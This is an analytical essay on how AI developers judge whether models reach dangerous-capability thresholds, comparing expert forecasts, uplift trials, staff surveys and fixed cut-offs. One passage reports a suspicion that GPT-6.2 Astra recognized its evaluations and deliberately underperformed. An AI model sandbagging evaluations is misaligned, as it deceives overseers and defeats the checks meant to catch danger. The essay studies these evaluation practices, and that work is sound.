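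In spring 2026, the panel expected faster progress. Its members forecast the longest programming task that an AI model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI models had made nearly all the progress that the experts had expected to take about eight months.

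### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Later in 2025 the institute had a chance to test forecasts of what AI would help people do. METR (2026) recounts that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran an uplift trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models.

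*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted before seeing the results. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three tasks. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
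|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The actual percentages mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial found no reliable difference between the groups. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between forecast and result. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 percent, about 21 people in the AI group should have succeeded.

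Parry and colleagues report that the virologists were the least accurate group. Most of their error came from expecting far too many beginners to succeed even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their routine work is to learn. They expected AI to improve the odds of success by a smaller factor than the superforecasters did, and their estimate was closer to the result. These comparisons are rough because they use group medians and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

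The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the tests and overestimated how much it would help people in both trials. A developer therefore can't correct its experts' forecasts by assuming that they always underestimate AI. Someone who had raised their expectations of AI because of the test scores would have made even worse forecasts of the 2025 trials.

### What averaging removes

A developer can ask several experts instead of one and average their answers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each estimate equals the truth plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a personal error that is independent of everyone else's and has variance s². The expected squared error of the average of n estimates is then

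b² + s²/n

Averaging the estimates of more experts reduces only the personal error. If the shared error is 10 percentage points and the typical personal error is 20, one expert will typically be off by about 22 points, the average of ten experts by about 12, and the average of a hundred by just over 10. Adding more experts can't bring the typical error below 10 points, because they all share that error.

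Averaging the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians improved accuracy because their personal inconsistencies partly canceled out. Averaging could not remove the much larger error that forecasters shared in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the trial's result and offered to pay them for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would reduce completion times by 39 percent and the machine learning experts predicted 38 percent, but AI increased them by 19 percent. The close agreement between the two fields could have been mistaken for confirmation, even though both groups were wrong by almost 60 percentage points.

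Bringing in people from different fields helps only if their errors differ. In the biology trial, every group's median forecast was higher than the actual success rate, both with and without AI. No weighted average of those medians could have been right, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it.

Choosing people by their forecasting record doesn't fully solve the problem either. Superforecasters came closest to the biology result, but in the 2022 tournament they gave lower probabilities than the experts did to the AI scores that occurred. In both cases they expected less from AI than the others did, which made them more accurate about biology, where AI had little effect, but less accurate in the tournament, where AI improved quickly.

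A developer that reports only the experts' average best guess also leaves out how uncertain each expert is and how much they disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who describe the institute's regular panel, asked people for a range of possible answers as well as a best guess. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between people. If those halves are equal, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical member's forecast.

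Discussion can make the estimates less independent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how participants in the 2022 tournament spent four months in staged discussions and were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. They could learn facts from each other but also pick up each other's mistakes, and both groups still underestimated AI progress.

The biology forecasters agreed much more closely after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Their median forecast for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was a 7 percent success rate in the AI group, with quartiles of 6 and 7.5 percent. In a group of about 77, those quartiles differ by roughly one person. It is hard to see how anyone could know so precisely what new models would do for beginners. The forecasters probably stayed close to the trial's result because it was the only one they had.

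Averaging estimates helps more if an organization collects them in writing before anyone discusses them. Kahneman and Klein also recommend a premortem to bring out doubts that a group has suppressed. Team members imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down why. A premortem might expose a shared error, though Kahneman and Klein report no test of it on AI capabilities.

### Forecasting a score and judging a model

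Most of these forecasts required skills that an evaluator may not need. To predict a test score in 2030, a forecaster has to guess how much companies will spend on computing and which training methods will work. An evaluator can use the finished model, read its answers and try better prompts. The poor forecasts of AI progress are therefore only weak evidence about the accuracy of holistic judgments of a finished model.

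Judging a model's effects requires inferring them from what it can do, and people who accept the same test score can disagree about that inference. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if models achieved various results on tests of AI research ability. METR reports significant disagreement about what such measurements imply.

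METR's first developer trial comes closer to an evaluator's situation because the developers had used the tools for many hours before making their final estimates. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Even in this trial, the developers judged how much AI had helped them with ordinary work, rather than whether a model could help someone else do something dangerous.

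In a better test, evaluators who had worked with a model would predict the result of its uplift trial before anyone knew the result. The biology forecasts came close to this, since the models in the trial already existed. But the institute had recruited people for their forecasting record or their knowledge of biology, not because they had spent weeks testing those models.

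## How AI developers have decided whether thresholds were reached

AI developers usually publish capability determinations in a model's system card, and Anthropic also issues periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models. For some of the tests in these documents, the developer chose a cut-off beforehand, so a reader can see where the developer stopped applying the rule and began using its own judgment.

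### A cut-off for AI research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could automate research and development (R&D), especially AI research. The company fears that such models could make AI progress extremely fast and upset the balance of power within and between nations. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it used an entry-level researcher or engineer on its own staff as the standard of comparison.

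Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists five pieces of evidence. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test. It saturated an internal suite of tasks about improving machine learning code, scoring close to the maximum on most of them. It scored 0.613 on another internal suite, which includes scaled-down versions of past projects by Anthropic's researchers. The other two pieces were a staff survey and a set of plots that track how quickly the company's models improve. Anthropic had low confidence in the plots.

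Opus 4.6's score of 0.613 was above the suite's cut-off of 0.6, which Anthropic calls a rule-out threshold. If the model had scored clearly below 0.6, Anthropic could have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher. A score above 0.6 means only that this test can't rule out a match. In the terms used for parole scores and tax credits, the cut-off is mechanical but not actuarial, because the suite's designer set it by judgment.

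A one-sided rule like this settles the question while models score far below the cut-off, but it stops helping once a model passes the cut-off and the decision becomes hard. Anthropic's published results include no higher score at which it would have treated Opus 4.6 as a researcher's equal. The company concluded that the model could not yet perform at that level, but acknowledged that this ability was harder to rule out than for earlier models. It also thought the model might be approaching parity on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success.

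### The survey of sixteen staff

Because Opus 4.6 had saturated one suite and passed the cut-off on the other, the conclusion depended mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They were to assume improvements in tooling and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met this standard.

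The staff's main reasons were that the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Earlier surveys had focused on especially heavy users, and Anthropic deliberately included a wider range of staff in this one. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

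METR had access to the survey questions and to summaries of what happened afterward. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems that a reader of Anthropic's summary could not have noticed.

The most serious problem is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent had to give the same answer. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 percent, Anthropic could have published the same result. A 40 percent chance that a model could soon replace a researcher would hardly support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1 percent", or letting people write in any percentage.

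Five of the 16 had also first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five again and explained in the Opus 4.6 system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It suggested that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

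METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had only summaries of the conversations, and saw no reason in them to think the pressure had been strong. But contacting only the people who gave alarming answers can bias the result even without any pressure. Suppose that four of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that one in four people in each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong answer. Six people will then say that the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. If the company goes back to only those six, the three who misread the question will correct themselves, and the count will fall to three. The company will miss the fourth believer, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, whereas going back to everyone would give the correct count of four.

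The survey's wording may have pushed people in the same direction. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction described it to staff as one of the main inputs for ruling "ASL-4" in or out. (Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are tiers of safeguards, and ASL-4 would have been a step up.) The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The questions also specified "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its Risk Report. METR considered the small sample and most of these wording problems minor. It gave more weight to its own finding that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, and it particularly doubted that staff could tell how much a model they had barely used might improve with better scaffolding.

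### A right conclusion on inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but didn't think the Risk Report had established this. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Other evidence persuaded it, chiefly its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

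The months of public use are the closest thing to an outcome in this case. If the model could have replaced researchers, some of its many users would probably have noticed. But this evidence came only after Anthropic had released the model. METR's official review began on March 6, 2026, and METR delivered the two versions on April 27, too late to inform the original decision, though the review could still correct the record. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it redacted nothing.

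METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, reasoning that if a model can't automate AI research, it probably can't automate dangerous work elsewhere. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for instance by comparing models with human experts in several fields. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast, and the survey's question about replacing an employee would not have detected this.

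### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

In the February report, Anthropic's policy already described the relevant capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. "Dramatically" left a lot of room for interpretation. By the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had set a number, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The company judged that it had not reached this threshold but was less confident of that than before.

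The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives more of the evidence. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code for Anthropic's products and systems, and the company thought its research had become significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

With the threshold set at a factor of two, nobody has to interpret the word "dramatically", but someone still has to estimate how fast research would be going without AI. Nobody observes that speed, just as the developers in METR's trial never found out how long a task would have taken them without the tool. In the February staff survey, the median respondent reported a productivity gain of 100 percent, which means working twice as fast. If research sped up by the same factor as the employees, Anthropic would already have been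 at the threshold in February. Research probably sped up less, since experiments also have to wait for computing time and other people's work, but someone has to judge how much of each person's gain carries over to the whole company.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In this case, the assessment changed because of real events rather than a test score or a survey.

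### How much help with a novel weapon is too much

Anthropic also rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, gives a fuller version of the new wording in its record *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The record cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, 2026, so Anthropic had made the change by about then.

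The new wording affects the answer. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but it said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. In August it again acknowledged that its models might provide significant uplift but found that they did not meet the threshold. A model that provides significant uplift would seem to "significantly help", so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have reached the same answer under the old wording without reading it very narrowly.

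Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. There is some support for this, since it apparently already read the threshold narrowly when it assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's card, more than a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and tended to make plans too complicated.

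The summary also reports two more structured exercises. In one, people used models to write virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other, no plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. These results support Anthropic's conclusion, but errors rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the trial may be too noisy to detect small improvements.

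"Functionally substitute" may also be easier to test than "significantly help", which requires someone to decide how much help is significant. To test substitution, a researcher could give one team a specialist and another the model, and compare what they produce. But a researcher would learn little from a test of full substitution about a model that does 80 percent of a specialist's work. The teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 had roughly this kind of partial help, since most said they had needed the model's help but none of their reports scored well for feasibility.

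Changing a threshold's wording makes it harder to learn from earlier determinations, whichever wording is better. "Not reached" findings made under different wordings can't be treated as a single track record, because they were based on different criteria. A parole board would have the same trouble checking the accuracy of its risk score if it changed its definition of a violation every few months.

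### Applying safeguards without settling the question

Anthropic has been more cautious about known biological and chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. It said it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for these safeguards, but it did not claim that the model had reached the threshold. It was still comfortable ruling out the need for them for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

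The main experiment was an uplift trial. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
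| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Level at which ASL-3 would apply | – | 2.8 |

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the cut-off of 2.8, and every plan written with the model contained critical failures. A rule that only compared the two ratios would have cleared it. But a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent, and participants using Opus 4 scored 63 percent with a margin of 13 points, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the cut-off. Anthropic also had a judgment from Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

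In both cases Anthropic went against a numerical cut-off, treating Opus 4 as potentially dangerous although it scored below its cut-off, and Opus 4.6 as unable to replace a researcher although it scored above its cut-off. The decision about Opus 4 is easier to defend, since missing a dangerous model is probably much worse than a false alarm. However, the Opus 4.6 cut-off was only a screen, so exceeding it was a weaker warning than reaching a level meant to trigger safeguards.

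Precautionary safeguards block some legitimate research, and once they are in place, the developer also has less reason to find out whether they were necessary. Anthropic didn't repeat the uplift trial for Opus 4.6 and instead reported the earlier figures for Opus 4. By then its models had outscored human experts on a test of virology knowledge, 48 percent to 22, and had beaten the human level on all four parts of a test of laboratory skills. On one of the longer virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set for ASL-3. These scores didn't change the decision, because the model already had the safeguards.

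### Judging a model by its predecessor

Anthropic has come closer to using a rule for models that are not its best. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the AI research threshold because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 was below the threshold and Sonnet 5 is weaker at everything relevant, Sonnet 5 must be below it too. Anyone with both models' scores could apply this rule and get the same answer.

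If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the rule carries that error over to every model cleared by comparison with it. The rule also depends on tests that can distinguish the models, which saturated tests can't do. And it doesn't apply to a new model that is better than all its predecessors, which is when a determination matters most.

Anthropic has also used looser comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic described Opus 5's AI research capabilities as "comparable" to those of Mythos 5, and added that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A "comparable" model can be slightly better on some tests, so the comparison alone doesn't settle whether a threshold was reached,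 and somebody has to judge whether the improvements are important.

In the same card, Anthropic said it would "treat" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities. This wording lets the company apply the CB-1 safeguards without asserting that the model has the capabilities.

Reaching a threshold also doesn't automatically commit Anthropic to every safeguard it recommends for that threshold, because its table of thresholds separates the safeguards it plans to adopt itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the difference to the limits on what a single developer can do.

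No outsider has to approve these decisions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports but had not asked for one by August 2026. The reports still give critics information they can use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi (2026) admits to being skeptical of the reports at first but now values how much Anthropic discloses voluntarily, some of it alarming.

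### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The three areas OpenAI tracks are cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, the last of which roughly corresponds to Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

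In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It stated outright that none reached High in self-improvement. As with Anthropic's use of the same verb, OpenAI can treat a model as High without proving that it is.

In September, OpenAI (2026) used firmer language for GPT-6 Astra, calling it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure any further improvement. OpenAI also suspected that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra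 took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the earlier family, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system.

Cybersecurity is the one area where developers can check a capability almost directly, because the threshold concerns working attacks on real software, which the software's makers can confirm. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker Mozilla classified as high-severity. With the model's help, they also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI raised the model's rating from High to Critical. Someone still has to judge how many such flaws, in how well protected a system, amount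 to Critical, but this depends much less on the graders' imagination than grading a plan for a hypothetical virus does.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with different ratings for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached High and Sol did not, while both were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was the first model with a High self-improvement rating that OpenAI released to outside users.

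In the framework's 2025 text, High in this area meant helping OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tested the models on five tasks, which are described by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Two belonged to an "Initial Stage":

- finding out why OpenAI research experiments had failed, from their code and logs
- writing small programs that run a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip

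The other three belonged to a "Secondary Stage":

- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing
- building models for machine learning competitions, with scores ranked against reference solutions

A computer can score all five tests, so two people who ran them should get about the same numbers. None of the tests directly measures how much a model helps a researcher in a normal week. To determine the level from the scores, OpenAI needed either a cut-off on each test or an overall judgment. Thezvi considers the tests insufficient by themselves but good enough when combined with a general impression from internal use. Combining them in this way is clinical judgment informed by some statistics.

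The gap between Astra and Sol also depended on the measure. It was substantial on several tests but very small on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A rule based on the index would probably have put both models on the same side of the threshold or depended on a tiny difference between them. OpenAI separated them by relying on tests of AI research in particular. This was sensible, since the index covers many abilities that don't matter for self-improvement, but it means the choice of tests largely determined the result.

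OpenAI fixes part of that choice in advance. The contents page of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists "evaluations used to assess" the High level for self-improvement separately from "additional informational assessments", and does much the same for the other two areas. If OpenAI keeps to this division, it can't pick whichever tests support the answer it prefers.

The evidence on biology conflicted. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own tests for the High level and improved slightly on those for Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both improvements and declines. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI kept the rating at High and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical.

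Thezvi suspects that Astra recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). The card reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. Nobody has shown that this lowered the biology scores, and the evaluators may just have used different tasks. But if the suspicion is right, a fixed cut-off on a test score would be a poor safeguard, because the model could deliberately score below it. An expert reading the transcripts might notice something odd, but might also be fooled.

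### Google's alert thresholds

Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google tests models for each dangerous level of capability and sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

Passing one of Google's alert thresholds, like passing Anthropic's 0.6 cut-off, can't settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Unlike Anthropic, Google decides beforehand that it must draw up a response when a model passes the alert threshold. The rule determines when people must look more closely, but they still judge what they find.

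### Which parts were fixed

The table separates the fixed part of each decision from the part that somebody had to judge. The companies made all these decisions about their own models.

| Decision | Main evidence | Fixed part | Judged part | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, known weapons: ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | Uplift trial, expert questioning | Cut-off of 2.8 times the internet-only score | Whether 2.53 was low enough to rule out the need | Anthropic |
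| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research: not reached | Two test suites, survey of 16 staff | Rule-out cut-off of 0.6 | What a score of 0.613 meant, and the survey answers | Anthropic, with METR's review after release |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AI research: not reached | Scores compared with Mythos 5 | Lower on every automated test | The earlier decision about Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| August 2026 Risk Report, AI research: not reached | Internal evidence on the speed of research | Doubling of the pace of progress | How fast research would go without AI | Anthropic |
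| Claude Mythos 5.2, novel weapons: not reached | Expert teams' reports, graders' time estimates | Wording of the threshold | Feasibility grades and their importance | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity: Critical | Working attacks, expert-led tests | Test problems and what counts as a working attack | How much attack ability is Critical | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, self-improvement: High for Astra only | Five scored tasks | List of tasks and how to score them | What the scores imply about help to researchers | OpenAI |
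| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks: alert, level not reached | Early-warning tests | Alert threshold | Whether the model had reached the level itself | Google |

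## Whether the finding carries over to AI capability calls

In each of these decisions, the company fixed some part in advance and judged the rest. The research on rules and experts suggests an argument for leaving less to judgment:

1. In many fields, mechanical rules have usually predicted as well as experts who weighed the evidence in their heads, and often better.
2. People who make a capability determination combine evidence in the same way as those experts did.
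3. The method that predicts more accurately should make the decision.

If all three premises are true, developers should determine capabilities by rule. No one seems to have published this argument, so it is reconstructed here from two separate bodies of work. The closest published discussion is by Goldfarb and colleagues. They cite Meehl and the later meta-analyses, and conclude that expertise is most reliable once someone has turned it into explicit procedures. They apply this to grading AI models' answers and don't discuss capability thresholds.

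### Five conditions that the studies met

The easiest premise to attack is that capability determinations resemble the decisions in the studies. The table compares capability determinations with Burgess's parole score on five conditions.

| Condition | Parole score | Capability determination | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes | Whether each man violated parole | Whether the model could have helped someone do serious harm, which usually stays unknown | No |
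| Many similar cases | 3,000 men with the same 21 facts | A few new models a year, with changing tests | No |
| Stable relations between cues and outcomes | A prison record means much the same for years | Tests and models change within months | Partly |
| Few possible answers | Violated or not | Reached or not, after an open-ended search for threats | Mostly |
| Scoring by averages | Share of correct predictions | Few decisions, and one mistake could outweigh the rest | Partly |

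The most serious difference is the lack of outcomes to check capability calls against. Developers sometimes learn that they wrongly cleared a model when outside testers get it to do what the developer thought it couldn't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it can. But developers almost never learn that they wrongly judged a model to be dangerous. A record of known errors would therefore contain almost only missed dangers, and anyone who adjusted a rule to fit that record would keep making it stricter.

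Dawes and colleagues considered a similar problem in a study of violence on a psychiatric ward. The clinicians' predictions looked poor, but the staff may have prevented some violence by taking precautions with the patients they expected to be violent. Dawes and colleagues were not persuaded by this explanation, because critics had to invent a new one for each study and had no data to support any of them. The explanation is much more plausible for AI, because developers routinely add safeguards to the models they judge dangerous.

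Capability determinations also don't meet the condition of having many similar cases. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights, so a rule based on five tests would need 75 to 100 models whose true status was known. A developer that made six determinations a year would need more than twelve years to reach 75. Developers could pool their cases. Dawes and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which the statistician Donald Rubin did this for 82 law schools. He moved each school's formula part of the way toward the average for all the schools, and the adjusted formulas generally predicted new students' performance better than either the school's own earlier formula or the average one. But the law schools all used the same admission test and college grades, while AI developers use different tests and word their thresholds differently.

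The relation between test scores and real-world ability is stable only within narrow limits. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that correctly answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but attackers' tasks don't come from the set. A score can also change a great deal while the model stays the same. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one type of software flaw at first, and 71 percent after researchers gave it better supporting software.

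Critics of the parole and diagnosis formulas also complained that formulas go out of date. Dawes and colleagues answered that researchers can update a formula from feedback, whereas clinicians seldom check how their patients turned out. An AI developer without outcome data can't update its rule this way, so the rule could go out of date without anyone noticing, as could its experts' intuitions.

Capability determinations come closest to meeting the condition that there be few possible answers. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that developers make many decisions in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", before a model has clearly crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels. Even with those levels, there would be few possible answers. The open-ended work is the earlier step of identifying how a model could do harm, and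 Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some of the ways. A rule could therefore give the final answer, but people would still have to work out what the threats are, which is the kind of question Meehl left to clinicians.

Capability calls could in principle be scored by their average result, with a heavy penalty for clearing a dangerous model. A parole board makes hundreds of decisions and can tolerate some mistakes, but a developer's average over a dozen models would depend almost entirely on whether one call was a disastrous mistake. Recht's proof that the right rule does best on average still holds, but it is little practical help when nobody knows the outcome rates on which that rule depends.

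None of this is evidence that experts judge AI capabilities well, since they lack the same outcome data. The comparative studies don't establish whether expert judgment or rules are more accurate here.

### Cut-offs chosen without outcomes

A threshold rule for AI is mechanical but not actuarial, because there are no outcomes from which to fit its weights or set its cut-off. For example, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. No model on the market had crossed it at that time, so nobody could have compared models above and below it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that neither this figure nor the European Union's 10²⁵ has a strong technical basis. It also cites a projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although the threshold was meant for a handful.

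The post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* suggests a rule that developers halt AI research when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The post chooses two months because a good researcher needs about that long to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. It calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" but defends committing to a concrete number beforehand.

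That defense is reasonable, because a company that has committed itself publicly can't quietly change the threshold when a profitable model approaches it. But this benefit comes from the commitment, and would exist even if the number predicted danger poorly. The success of parole scores, which their designers could check against later behavior, doesn't support choosing two months over one or four. It is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts.

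### The part of the finding that doesn't need outcomes

Inconsistency is one reason for the experts' poor results, and it causes errors whether or not anyone records outcomes. If two evaluators reach opposite conclusions from the same test results, one of them is wrong. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on whether language models can tell what an automated checker is able to verify, uses three terms from research on judgment to describe this inconsistency. Level noise means that some raters are stricter than others on average, pattern noise means that raters differ over particular cases, and occasion noise means that a rater disagrees with their own earlier rating. A fixed rule removes all three from the step of combining the evidence, but any grades that experts supply to the rule will still contain them.

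Experts on AI misuse do make inconsistent judgments. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked experts how much a model that could solve certain test problems would help ransomware attackers. The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower, which would mean that the model hinders attackers. Another gave the same estimate for every test problem tied to one risk factor, although a model that solves harder problems should generally help more. Both mistakes are visible without outcome data, and a rule could have prevented them.

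Experts sometimes disagree for coherent reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts who rated the safety of AI responses disagreed most about the most safety-critical items. Interviews showed that their approaches were coherent but incompatible. Some put safety first, some engagement, and others gave more weight to culture. The paper calls averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises". If AI evaluators disagree because one worries about amateurs and another about governments, a formula can make their answers uniform, but whoever writes the formula has to settle that dispute first.

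Equal weights also work without outcome data, since they need only the direction of each cue, and for most capability tests a higher score clearly means more danger. Dawes and colleagues add that the choice of weights matters least when the cues are positively related. This is probably true of many AI tests, since a generally better model tends to do better on most of them. For the same reason, the total may mostly measure general ability and miss a model that is unusually good at biology. The total also only ranks models, so it can't show whether they are below the threshold.

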